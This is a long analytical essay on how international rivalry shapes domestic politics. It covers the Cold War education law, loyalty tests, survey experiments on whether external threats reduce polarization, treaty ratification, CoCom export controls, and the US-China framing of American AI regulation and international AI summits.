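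The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded that Soviet schools were better at teaching science. Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress declared in the act's opening section that "the security of the Nation requires the fullest development of the mental resources" of young people.

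Demand for federal education money predated Sputnik. Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama was working on a student aid bill before the launch, and earlier proposals had failed over segregation, church schools and fears of federal control. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, later recalled urging its chairman to use Sputnik to get a bill through, and took credit for putting "defense" in the title. The rivalry thus helped supporters of an existing reform overcome their opponents. It also influenced the contents of the law, which favored subjects with a military use, and Congress replaced most of the proposed scholarships with loans.

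The loan program continued under other names until 2017, a quarter-century after the Soviet Union dissolved. By then it had millions of former borrowers and support in the universities, and few people thought of it as a defense measure.

But military competition also takes money away from reform. NSC-68, a 1950 U.S. strategy paper, recommended deferring some domestic programs if necessary to pay for rearmament. The United States pressed Denmark to spend more on its military while Social Democratic governments there were trying to expand the welfare state, and Danish Communists told voters that NATO threatened their benefits. A government short of trained people has a reason to spend on schools, but it may pay for them by neglecting people whose skills it doesn't need.

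### Sudden shifts in power

How a rivalry ends may change more governments than the pressure it creates while it lasts. Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017) argues that democracy spread in bursts during the twentieth century because great powers suddenly rose and fell. A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, or reward other countries for adopting it, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Sometimes other countries copy a power because it has just won, even if it does very little to encourage them. Statistical tests in Gunitsky's *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) support a link between these shifts in power and waves of democracy, fascism and communism, independent of domestic conditions.

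Imitating other states can weaken democracy as easily as strengthen it. Fascism gained admirers abroad as Germany recovered from the Depression while the United States was still struggling. Many democratic gains were also temporary, because countries adopted elections under outside pressure that later faded. In the talk *its a cold cold cold war*, Gunitsky counted 27 countries that had become more democratic after 1991 and then slid back.

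The end of the Cold War is the hardest case for this theory. In Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), the political scientist Kyle Lascurettes pointed out that the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States on a standard index of national power in the mid-1980s. Most of its decline came in 1990–92, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had begun to fall. Gunitsky accepted that Soviet reforms had caused the shock, so domestic change came first in this case.

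The theory mainly concerns countries changing their whole system of government, so it explains less about reform within an established democracy. It suggests that a slow contest between the United States and China should lead fewer countries to change systems than a sudden collapse of either would. Gunitsky considers a sudden American decline a much greater danger to democracy than a gradual Chinese rise.

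### Loyalty tests and secrecy

The Cold War also led the American government to investigate its own citizens' beliefs. In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of everyone taking a job in the executive branch. In 1951 he lowered the standard of proof to a "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty. Dudziak records that investigators reopened the cases of 565 employees they had already cleared. Senator Joseph McCarthy built a career on accusing officials of communist sympathies, often with little evidence. The Supreme Court, which decided Brown in 1954 under a new chief justice, had upheld several loyalty laws, including one in 1952 that barred members of listed organizations from teaching in New York's public schools.

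The same people were often responsible for both the reforms and the repression. Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948, a year after setting up the loyalty program. Congress required students who took loans under the 1958 education law to swear that they did not support any organization that advocated overthrowing the government. Several universities withdrew from the loan program in protest before Congress repealed the requirement in 1962. Anticommunism also allowed segregationists to attack integration as a communist project.

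Secrecy also grew, and it has outlasted most of the loyalty tests. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, still in force, lets the government forbid inventors to publish patent applications. By contrast, the Supreme Court struck down the New York teaching law in 1967, before the Cold War ended.

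These measures sometimes damaged the scientific effort they were supposed to protect. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States deported him in 1955 to China, where he led development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

In *The Rivalry Peril* (2025), Van Jackson and Michael Brenes warn against repeating this history with China. They argue that competition with an authoritarian power strengthens militarism, feeds racism against Asian Americans and makes dissent look disloyal, rather than renewing American democracy. Some recent evidence supports them. The Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage, but several prosecutions of academics collapsed and the department ended the program in 2022.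 Gunitsky has suggested the opposite, as a provocation: a cold war with China might restore some agreement between the American parties. Experiments on polarization test that claim more directly.

Jackson and Brenes are right that nostalgia for the Cold War leaves out its victims. Their argument is weaker as a general account of rivalry, because officials sometimes used the Soviet threat to do things reformers had wanted for years, as the segregation briefs and the education law show. Whether a rivalry helps or hurts a reform seems to depend a good deal on who manages to present their cause as helping to win.

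### The race with China in American AI law

American arguments about AI law have followed this pattern closely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. That March, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state regulation and warned that China could benefit from a patchwork of state laws. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. In November President Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules.

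Other people have used competition with China to argue for regulation. In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office to review advanced models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. It did not become law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended in March 2025 that the government test models for national security risks and that laboratories improve their security. If spies can copy a model, it gives its developer's country no lead, so even someone who cares only about beating China has reason to support rules against theft.

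The Trump administration accepted part of both arguments. In its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, it discouraged federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules but also told a federal center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. This is roughly what one would expect from a government reforming to compete. Such a government will favor research money, security and tests for weapons-related abilities, because these protect or increase its power. It has less reason to make developers liable for harm or to delay a release. Rules that do so need other supporters, such as parents, workers or people who fear losing control of AI.

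In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing the United States to build superintelligence and gain decisive dominance, and argued that talk of such a race served to justify haste and resist regulation. This talk could also create the race it describes if Chinese leaders conclude that Washington is seeking dominance and respond in kind. The argument is weaker for Chinese companies than for the government, since DeepSeek's founder has openly made human-level AI the company's goal. It also doesn't show that China would stay behind if American developers slowed down. But the usual warning that regulation will hand victory to China leaves out that China regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative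 AI services to the public, although much of that assessment concerns political content.

American states kept passing AI laws despite the argument that the country is in a race with its adversaries. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries. About a week later Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report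 a safety incident.

California's and New York's AI laws owe little to rivalry with China. California's grew out of a stricter bill, vetoed by Governor Newsom, that state legislators had introduced in early 2024, almost a year before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The argument that state laws would help China may still have weakened what passed. Before signing New York's law, Governor Hochul cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. But opponents had also complained about cost and conflicting rules, and it is hard to tell which complaint persuaded her.

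## Whether an outside threat unites parties and the public

The suggestion that a cold war with China might bring the American parties together is a version of the external threat hypothesis. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when the sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that groups keep peace among their own members because they have to fight outsiders. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several political scientists blamed the growing hostility between Democrats and Republicans on the loss of a common enemy. In 2012 Joseph Bafumi and Joseph Parent predicted that this hostility would gradually fade as China grew stronger.

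The Cold War is weaker evidence than it looks that an outside threat unites parties and the public, because the theory came from that case and researchers can't also use it as a test. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick 2021) lists several other changes from about the time the Cold War ended: the southern states' shift to the Republican Party, rising inequality, more partisan news media, and changes in Congress that rewarded party discipline. Any of these might have driven the parties apart even if the Soviet Union had survived.

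Myrick distinguishes two ways a threat could unite people. The information mechanism concerns opinions about the rival. When a foreign government invades a neighbor or tests a missile, the president usually knows more than the opposition about how serious it is. Opposition politicians defer to the president, voters hear much the same message from both parties, and views of the rival converge. The identity mechanism concerns feelings about fellow citizens. Danger reminds people that they are Americans as well as Democrats or Republicans, which reduces affective polarization, the dislike of the other party's supporters. Either mechanism could work without the other, so two parties might agree entirely about China and still detest each other.

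### Speeches and polls

To look for the information mechanism in Congress, Myrick identified 71 security crises that 30 foreign countries caused for the United States between 1873 and 2015, then collected the speeches that mentioned any of those countries from the Congressional Record, the official transcript. Speeches gave her much more evidence than votes would have. From 2000 to 2015, Congress held 18 roll-call votes related to North Korea, while its members made 4,468 speeches that discussed it. For each country in each two-year Congress, she trained a program to guess a speaker's party from the words used. If the program is right only half the time, which is no better than chance, the two parties talk about that country in much the same way. The more often it is right, the more their language differs.

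If threats unite politicians, the program should do worse on speech about a country that has just caused a crisis. The effects were small and inconsistent, never more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. When Myrick compared each country only with itself at other times, crises were associated with less partisan speech, but the result lost statistical significance once she allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given Congress. A few crises before 1940 account for most of the pattern. Crises involving the Soviet Union gave similar results to the rest. Since 1940, speech about countries in crisis has followed the general trend in Congress, with little partisanship in the early Cold War and steadily more from the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was still a threat.

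This method measures differences in vocabulary, which aren't always differences over policy. Two parties could both want sanctions on Iran but give different reasons. Still, speech was most partisan about countries over which the parties did disagree, such as Iraq in 2007–08 and Libya after the 2012 attack on the American consulate in Benghazi.

To test the identity mechanism, Myrick used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012, with about 1.8 million responses. She measured the gap in presidential approval between the president's party and the other party. During a crisis, the gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of this effect had disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Crises that led to fighting may have had somewhat longer effects. Domestic politics mattered far more. When polarization in Congress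 rose by one standard deviation, the approval gap rose by about 0.75 standard deviations.

The approval gap is an imperfect measure of affective polarization, because a Democrat can support a Republican president in an emergency without liking Republican voters any better. Myrick shows that the gap correlates closely (0.87) with a standard survey measure of dislike between the parties, but that survey runs too rarely to show whether the two also move together over a few weeks. If anything, using approval ratings makes her result stronger evidence against the hypothesis, since one would most expect a burst of unity to show up in a president's popularity.

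The attacks of September 11, 2001 were probably the closest thing since the Cold War to a shock on the scale of the Soviet threat. They brought Americans together, but within two years speeches about foreign adversaries were more partisan, and the gap between the parties in presidential approval was wider, than at any earlier point in Myrick's data.

### Experiments on the threat from China

A rivalry lasts longer than a crisis and poses a vaguer danger, so Myrick also ran a survey experiment in June 2019 with 2,500 American adults. A fifth of them read nothing. The others read a summary of a real intelligence assessment of the threat from China's military expansion, spying and ability to attack power grids. Half of these readers were told that the assessment came from nonpartisan experts, and half that it came from the Trump administration. Some versions added a prediction that an "ideological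 battle" with China would threaten democracy and human rights.

When the warning came from the experts, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether China was a threat was about a third as large as among people who had read nothing. When the same warning came from Trump, Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not respond, so the gap was about twice as large as among people who had read nothing. The partisan gap over using military force against China was also about nine percentage points larger when the warning came from Trump than when it came from the experts.

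None of the warnings clearly improved feelings between the parties. Respondents rated Democrats and Republicans on a scale from 0 to 100, and reading about China reduced the difference between the two ratings by only one to three points, which was not statistically significant. The extra sentence about ideology did not help either. This is some evidence against the idea that an enemy with opposed principles is especially likely to unite a democracy, although reading one sentence is a much weaker influence than decades of official anticommunism.

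The experiment named only one politician, Trump, so it could not show whether any partisan messenger would divide people. Yeung and Xu therefore added Biden in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the US?* In September 2023, they surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Respondents read a warning about China from Biden, Trump or nonpartisan experts, or read nothing. They then gave their views on military spending, trade with China, aid to strategic industries, and limits on scientific exchange.

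The warnings made supporters of both parties favor tougher policies, whoever delivered them. All 24 estimates, one for each combination of party, messenger and policy, were in that direction. The gap between the parties changed by a statistically significant amount in only one case. Biden's warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange more among Democrats, who had been less keen on it, which narrowed the gap. Trump's warning may have slightly widened the gap on military spending, but the evidence was weak. Affective polarization did not fall on any of Yeung and Xu's four measures, which included trust in the other party and willingness to mix socially with its supporters.

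They think the results differ from Myrick's because Americans had largely come to agree about China by 2023, so people no longer cared who was warning them. Respondents who read nothing did see China as a greater threat than their counterparts in 2019. But Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, question how strong this agreement was. In December 2022 they asked about 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public how threatening they found the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad. On a seven-point scale, Republicans rated it more threatening than Democrats did, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 points among people who had held senior government posts.

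The Belt and Road Initiative is only one part of what China does, and people could dismiss it while still fearing the Chinese navy. An analysis in China Focus found that important bipartisan bills on China became much more common in Congress from 2017–18 onward. The two findings are compatible, since both parties may regard China as a rival and back many of the same bills while disagreeing about how dangerous it is. That disagreement would matter a great deal if a president signed a treaty with Beijing.

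Lin and Ralston also tested whether conciliatory Chinese statements would reassure Americans. Think-tank researchers rated the threat half a point lower when told that China was forgiving or restructuring African debts. Nothing reassured the former officials as a group, and the argument that China was only doing what the United States does made them slightly more suspicious.

### When leaders agree about the danger

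The most hopeful evidence comes from *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney 2025), which argues that a threat unites people only if it is vivid and leaders of both parties agree about it. In a series of experiments, Schwartz and Tierney gave Americans a much more dramatic and detailed account of the danger from China than earlier researchers had used. The account alone did not reduce polarization, but it reduced it significantly when respondents also learned that Democratic and Republican policymakers agreed that the threat was serious.

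This exception to the other results is less encouraging than it seems, because the unity depends on agreement between party leaders, which a polarized country lacks. The same respondents also became more willing to break the norms that limit the use of force against China. A public united in this way may be less interested in an arms agreement than a divided one.

Kaiser and Seier (2023), in *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?*, cast some doubt on the second condition. They had 1,403 Americans read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the parties' disagreement over how to respond to it, or raindrops on a car window. Those who read about raindrops rated their own party an average of 51.4 points above the other one. Reading about the invasion reduced this gap by 2.9 points. It also made people about 6.5 percentage points more likely to give way in a game in which two players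 earned real money only if they agreed. The results did not differ significantly between the article that stressed party disagreement and the one about the invasion alone. Perhaps people can disagree about how to respond to a danger while accepting that it is real, whereas in 2019 the Democrats in Myrick's study doubted the warning itself.

The effect in the Ukraine experiment is statistically significant, but it is about the same size as the upper end of Myrick's estimates for China, which were not significant. The studies' findings are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Reading about a foreign enemy can change what people think of that enemy, especially if they trust the source, but it does very little to make them like the other party. A drop of three points from fifty would hardly be noticeable in daily life.

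### What experiments can't show about long rivalries

The Cold War lasted more than forty years and affected what children learned at school, who could hold office and which politicians rose in each party. An experiment measures how people feel a few minutes after reading a page or two about China. It compares them with people who haven't just read about China, but both groups have been hearing about the country for years. If a long rivalry had already made everyone a little more united, both groups would show it equally and the experiment would not detect it.

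Comparing countries avoids this problem but creates others, because countries with long rivalries differ in many ways from countries without them. One such study, *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, finds that threats from rival states increase unrest and challenges to the government, and that governments respond with more repression. This resembles the loyalty investigations of the early Cold War more than it resembles national unity.

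Myrick accepts that small countries with hostile neighbors may respond differently from the United States, and that much depends on what the parties were already fighting about. A foreign threat is more likely to divide people where the parties' main dispute is over policy toward the enemy, as in South Korea. The country has faced a hostile, communist North Korea for seventy years, yet in December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and accused the opposition of siding with it. Parliament voted the decree down within hours.

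### Whether division emboldens a rival

American officials often say that the country's divisions invite aggression. Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested this partly through a March 2022 survey of 2,046 adults in mainland China. Half of them read an account of American polarization based on articles in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. These readers were no more likely than the others to want a more assertive policy toward the United States, even over Taiwan. On average, both groups expected the United States to become slightly weaker, and reading about its divisions did not significantly change that expectation.

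The other test used the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Myrick and Wang compared how eight American rivals, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, behaved toward the United States with how they behaved toward other countries they regularly dealt with. The eight became more hostile to the United States for about ten days, mostly in words, with Chinese and Russian officials mocking American democracy. There was no sign of lasting or more serious hostility in the sixty days after the attack.

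The survey provides little evidence about Xi Jinping and his advisers, who don't need public approval to act, and neither test could detect a decision that takes years, such as planning an invasion. Rivals may also hold back because a president in trouble at home might welcome a foreign enemy. The evidence does rule out, fairly convincingly, the idea that every American political crisis sets off a foreign one. Myrick and Wang see more danger in polarization's effect on American commitments, including agreements with adversaries.

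### Why hawkish presidents win ratification more easily

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president almost always needs help from the other party. Hawks, who put a high value on military strength, seem to get this help more easily than doves. The common saying that only Nixon, a lifelong anticommunist, could have gone to China is nearly right, according to Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) in *The Ratification Premium*. They think a dove could have gone too, but would have had to make more concessions to win support.

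In their model, each politician judges a level of military spending by the formula

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

where m is the share of resources that the politician's own country spends on its military and n is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what is left for other purposes. The second is the country's share of international influence, which depends on how its spending compares with its rival's, multiplied by how much the politician values that influence, g. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

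Suppose that both countries spend 0.25 on weapons, and that a treaty would cut both to 0.16. For a hawk with a g of 1, the status quo is worth 1.25. The treaty is worth 1.34 if the rival complies, but only 1.23 if the rival keeps spending 0.25. This hawk will sign only if the rival seems trustworthy. For a dove with a g of 0.64, the status quo is worth 1.07, and the treaty is worth 1.16 if the rival complies and 1.09 if the rival cheats. The dove, who already wanted to spend less on weapons, gains either way.

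Most senators can't judge for themselves whether the rival will comply, because they see less intelligence than the president does. They can learn something from the president's signature only if the president is a hawk, since a hawk would not have signed a bad treaty. A dovish president therefore needs a knowledgeable, fairly hawkish senator to vouch for the treaty. That senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

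In the model, other senators can trust even an endorsement that the president won through concessions, because they see how much the president conceded. A hawkish specialist would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one, so moderate concessions suggest that the treaty is safe. In practice, it must be harder to tell how much the president conceded for the endorsement, since senators bargain over many things at once and a concession can have several causes.

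In this model, a senator who gains from denying the other party's president a success behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator, so outside observers cannot tell the two apart. As polarization increases that partisan gain, presidents have to offer senators more, settle for smaller arms cuts, or avoid the Senate.

### SALT II, the test ban and New START

The voting record is short but fits this account. The Senate approved Nixon's 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses by 88 votes to 2 and Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5. No senator voted against the treaty George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002. Three treaties signed by Democratic presidents had much more trouble in the Senate.

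Carter signed SALT II in June 1979 and spent the rest of the year seeking Senate votes for it. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and respected defense specialist, wanted large increases in military spending. Kreps and colleagues think Carter was close to trading such increases for votes when events abroad made the deal too difficult politically. That fall Americans learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended the treaty's chances of ratification. Both governments still largely kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

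A foreign threat can unite parties without helping a democracy make agreements. The invasion moved many Democrats closer to the Republican view of the Soviet Union, but as the Senate became more united about the danger, it became less willing to approve any agreement with Moscow.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, failed in the Senate when the United States had no great rival. Clinton signed it in 1996, but on October 13, 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favor. According to Bower (2008), the vote was widely seen as the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. Partisanship certainly played a part. The Republican leadership held the vote even though 62 senators had asked to postpone it. But opponents also had serious objections, mainly that small underground tests might escape detection and that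 American warheads might become unreliable without testing. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported arms control for years, voted no. In 2023 Russia withdrew its own ratification, citing the American failure to ratify.

Lugar voted for New START, which Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed in April 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed, with support from about a third of the Republicans who voted. To win approval, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against the treaty, but others who had wanted the money voted in favor. Voters put little pressure on senators either way. In a December poll, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the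 treaty.

So the dove's disadvantage was partly a matter of paying for new weapons, and total military effort fell by less than the treaty's numbers implied. Russia does not seem to have objected. The evidence for the theory is still limited. The treaties differed in substance as well as in who signed them, and the 2002 treaty required so little of either side that there wasn't much to oppose. Democratic presidents have also won some easy votes, and overall ratification rates do not differ significantly between the parties. Not every hawk has the advantage, since the most hawkish presidents don't want a treaty at all.

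### A divided democracy as a treaty partner

Scholars have generally thought that democracies make good partners because their policies change little from one government to the next and breaking a public promise hurts their leaders politically. Myrick's 2025 book, *Polarization and International Politics*, argues that extreme partisanship weakens these advantages. When parties disagree sharply about foreign policy, an election can reverse it. A president also loses little by breaking a predecessor's promise, and may even gain, if voters judge everything by party.

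Presidents who can't get two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty can make an agreement without the Senate. Obama did this with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which almost every Republican in Congress opposed, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Although political upheaval can help states reach an agreement, as Vaynman argues, it also makes the agreement easier to leave.

In a survey experiment across several countries, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) tested how American politics affects the credibility of American nuclear promises among foreign publics. Which party was in power made little difference. But polarization among the American public reduced trust whichever party held the White House or Congress, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*. If so, a change of president alone won't restore that trust.

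Ratification gives a treaty only limited protection. The Senate approved Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty almost unanimously in 1972, but George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 and did not need the Senate's permission.

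## Whether a common rival keeps democratic allies together

Doubts about American promises matter because the United States can rarely handle a rival bloc alone. If it refused to sell the Soviet Union a machine tool and Japan sold one instead, the United States would lose the sale and the Soviet Union would still get the tool. Several countries make most of the technology that rivals compete over, so both export limits and safety standards depend on allies acting together.

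### Why allies unite and why they still split

Walt's balance-of-threat theory holds that states ally against threats. If so, existing allies should cooperate more closely when their common enemy is more dangerous, and members near the enemy should be more eager to cooperate than those far away. But the theory is mainly about whom states side with, and allies who agree on who the enemy is can still disagree about what to do and who should pay.

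The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser pointed out in 1966 that American power protected small NATO members whether or not they contributed much, which gave them a reason to leave most of the spending to the United States. Export limits create a similar temptation. Suppose that selling a machine to the rival earns one ally $50 million but forces the alliance as a whole to spend another $200 million on defense. If that ally pays a tenth of that extra spending, or $20 million, it still comes out $30 million ahead. If another ally would make the sale anyway, refusing to sell doesn't even save the $20 million. The allies then face a prisoner's dilemma with one another.

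Democratic allies may also disagree about whether trade with the rival is dangerous. West Germany sold much more to the Soviet bloc than the United States did, and many of its politicians thought that trade made Moscow less aggressive and made life easier for Germans in the East.

In 1984, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described another source of division. Each ally fears that its partner won't help in a crisis (abandonment) and that its partner will drag it into a war it doesn't want (entrapment). Steps that reduce one fear tend to increase the other. When the United States confronted the Soviet Union, Western Europeans worried about a war on their territory, and when it negotiated, they worried that the superpowers would settle matters without consulting them.

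### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1989 its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods that companies could not freely sell to communist countries. The committee was not based on a treaty, and for years its members avoided discussing it in public.

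CoCom decided by unanimity. A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item asked the others for an exception, and one objection, such as the United States objecting to a West German sale, was normally enough to stop it. Adding an item to the list also required everyone's consent, so West Germany could refuse to make the list longer. Each government enforced the decisions through its own laws, customs officers and courts.

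The committee's early history fits balance-of-threat theory fairly well. The lists were longest during the Korean War, and members cut them substantially in 1954, a year after the fighting stopped. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, and most other members followed despite American objections. But American leverage was also shrinking in those years. A 1951 law let Washington cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and that threat weakened as Europe recovered and needed less aid. The allies may therefore have cooperated early on partly to keep American aid.

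In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, the United States asked for more exceptions to CoCom's export controls than any other member, which made it harder to refuse other members' requests. CoCom closed in March 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, included Russia and gave members no veto over one another's sales.

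### The Siberian pipeline and the Toshiba case

The worst dispute came when the Soviet threat was growing. In the early 1980s, Western European companies agreed to supply pipe and compressors for a pipeline running about 4,500 kilometers from Siberia, which the Soviet Union would pay for with gas sales. The Reagan administration objected that the pipeline would make Europe dependent on Moscow and earn the Soviet government money for weapons. CoCom could not stop the project because its European members did not agree that the equipment was strategic.

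After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment to American designs under license, including European firms that built turbines with General Electric technology. This applied American law to contracts that European companies had already signed. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all rejected the ban, and the French government ordered the French subsidiary of an American company, Dresser, to deliver its compressors. The United States punished several of the companies by denying them American goods. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and announced that the allies had agreed to tighten their trade policies, but France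 denied that it had agreed to this. Gas reached Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

Europeans were angry largely because the costs were unequal. Reagan had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, which pleased American farmers, and then asked Europeans to give up a major industrial contract during a recession. Even Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and probably his closest ally, opposed him.

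The pipeline dispute counts against the simple form of balance-of-threat theory. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and new Soviet missiles were aimed at Western Europe, yet the countries closest to the Soviet army resisted American sanctions hardest. Walt's defenders can answer that no one left NATO, and that Britain, West Germany and Italy accepted American missiles a year later. This is a good defense of the theory as it applies to the alliance, but those who make it concede that a growing threat doesn't produce agreement on trade.

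In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, companies secretly broke CoCom's export rules. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The rules prohibited the sale, so the exporters described the machines as a simpler model in their license applications. The first machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, and CoCom learned of them only in late 1985, when an employee of a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal wrote to the committee.

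After the scandal became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress restricted imports from the companies responsible. Japan and Norway prosecuted people involved and strengthened their export laws. American officials argued that the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. They may have helped, but some quieter submarines had entered service before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines.

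Democratic allies still needed to check on one another despite their shared fear of the Soviet Union. In the pipeline dispute, the European governments openly rejected the restriction, and the United States backed down. In the Toshiba case, Japan and Norway had accepted the rule but enforced it poorly, and American pressure worked, partly because Toshiba needed the American market.

### Disputes over arms control within NATO

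The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Britain had pressed for a ban for years. West Germany feared that the treaty would help East Germany gain recognition as a state, since both could sign it, and joined only after the United States reassured it. France refused to sign. It had first tested a bomb in 1960 and still needed tests that the other nuclear powers had already done, so the treaty would have kept it behind them. President Kennedy offered technical help in return for a signature, but President de Gaulle declined. He doubted that any American president would risk New York to save Paris, and an ally that fears abandonment has a strong reason to want its own weapons. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

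China, then nominally a Soviet ally, also rejected the treaty while it was still developing its weapons. A country that is behind two leading rivals can see a limit they both accept as an attempt to keep it behind, whichever bloc it belongs to.

NATO's members also argued over the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and over talks on reducing armies in Central Europe. In *Issues of arms control in transatlantic relations (1963–1975)*, Veselov (2024) examines these disputes and the one over the test ban, and concludes that the United States had the final say each time but that its allies significantly affected the negotiations and the terms.

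In its 1979 decision on missiles, NATO responded to both of the fears that Snyder described. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, worried that Soviet–American limits on long-range weapons would leave Europe exposed to shorter-range ones. In December 1979 NATO agreed to put 572 American missiles in five European countries starting in 1983, while offering Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The missiles addressed the fear of abandonment by tying American nuclear forces more closely to Europe's defense. The talks addressed the fear of entrapment and allowed governments to tell voters that the missiles might never be needed.

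The agreement barely survived. West Germany refused to be the only country on the continent to accept the missiles, and Belgium and the Netherlands postponed their final decisions until 1985. Hundreds of thousands of people protested in Bonn, London and The Hague. The West German parliament approved deployment in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. The 1987 INF Treaty later removed the missiles on both sides. The allies did respond jointly to a new threat, as Walt's theory would predict, but they probably would not have done so without the offer to negotiate. Talks with a rival can therefore help keep an alliance together, although they can also divide it.

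### The AI summits

China threatens democracies less evenly than the Soviet Union did. It is close to Japan, Taiwan and India and far from Europe, so balance-of-threat theory implies that Asian partners should be more willing than European ones to join American measures against it. Some dangers from AI don't come from any rival state. For example, a model that criminals can use to attack hospitals is a problem for every government, wherever its developer is based.

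The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, tried to address those common dangers. Britain invited China despite objections from some Conservative politicians. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognized that advanced models could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on them. On the second day a smaller group, without China, supported government testing of new models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on AI risks, but China attended without signing it.

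Western governments split at the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, had signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but that the United States and Britain had not. The official list of signatories from the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) also includes Japan, Australia, South Korea, Canada and most of the European Union. The willingness of these countries to join China in signing a text that Washington rejected suggests that a common rival does not reliably keep allies in line.

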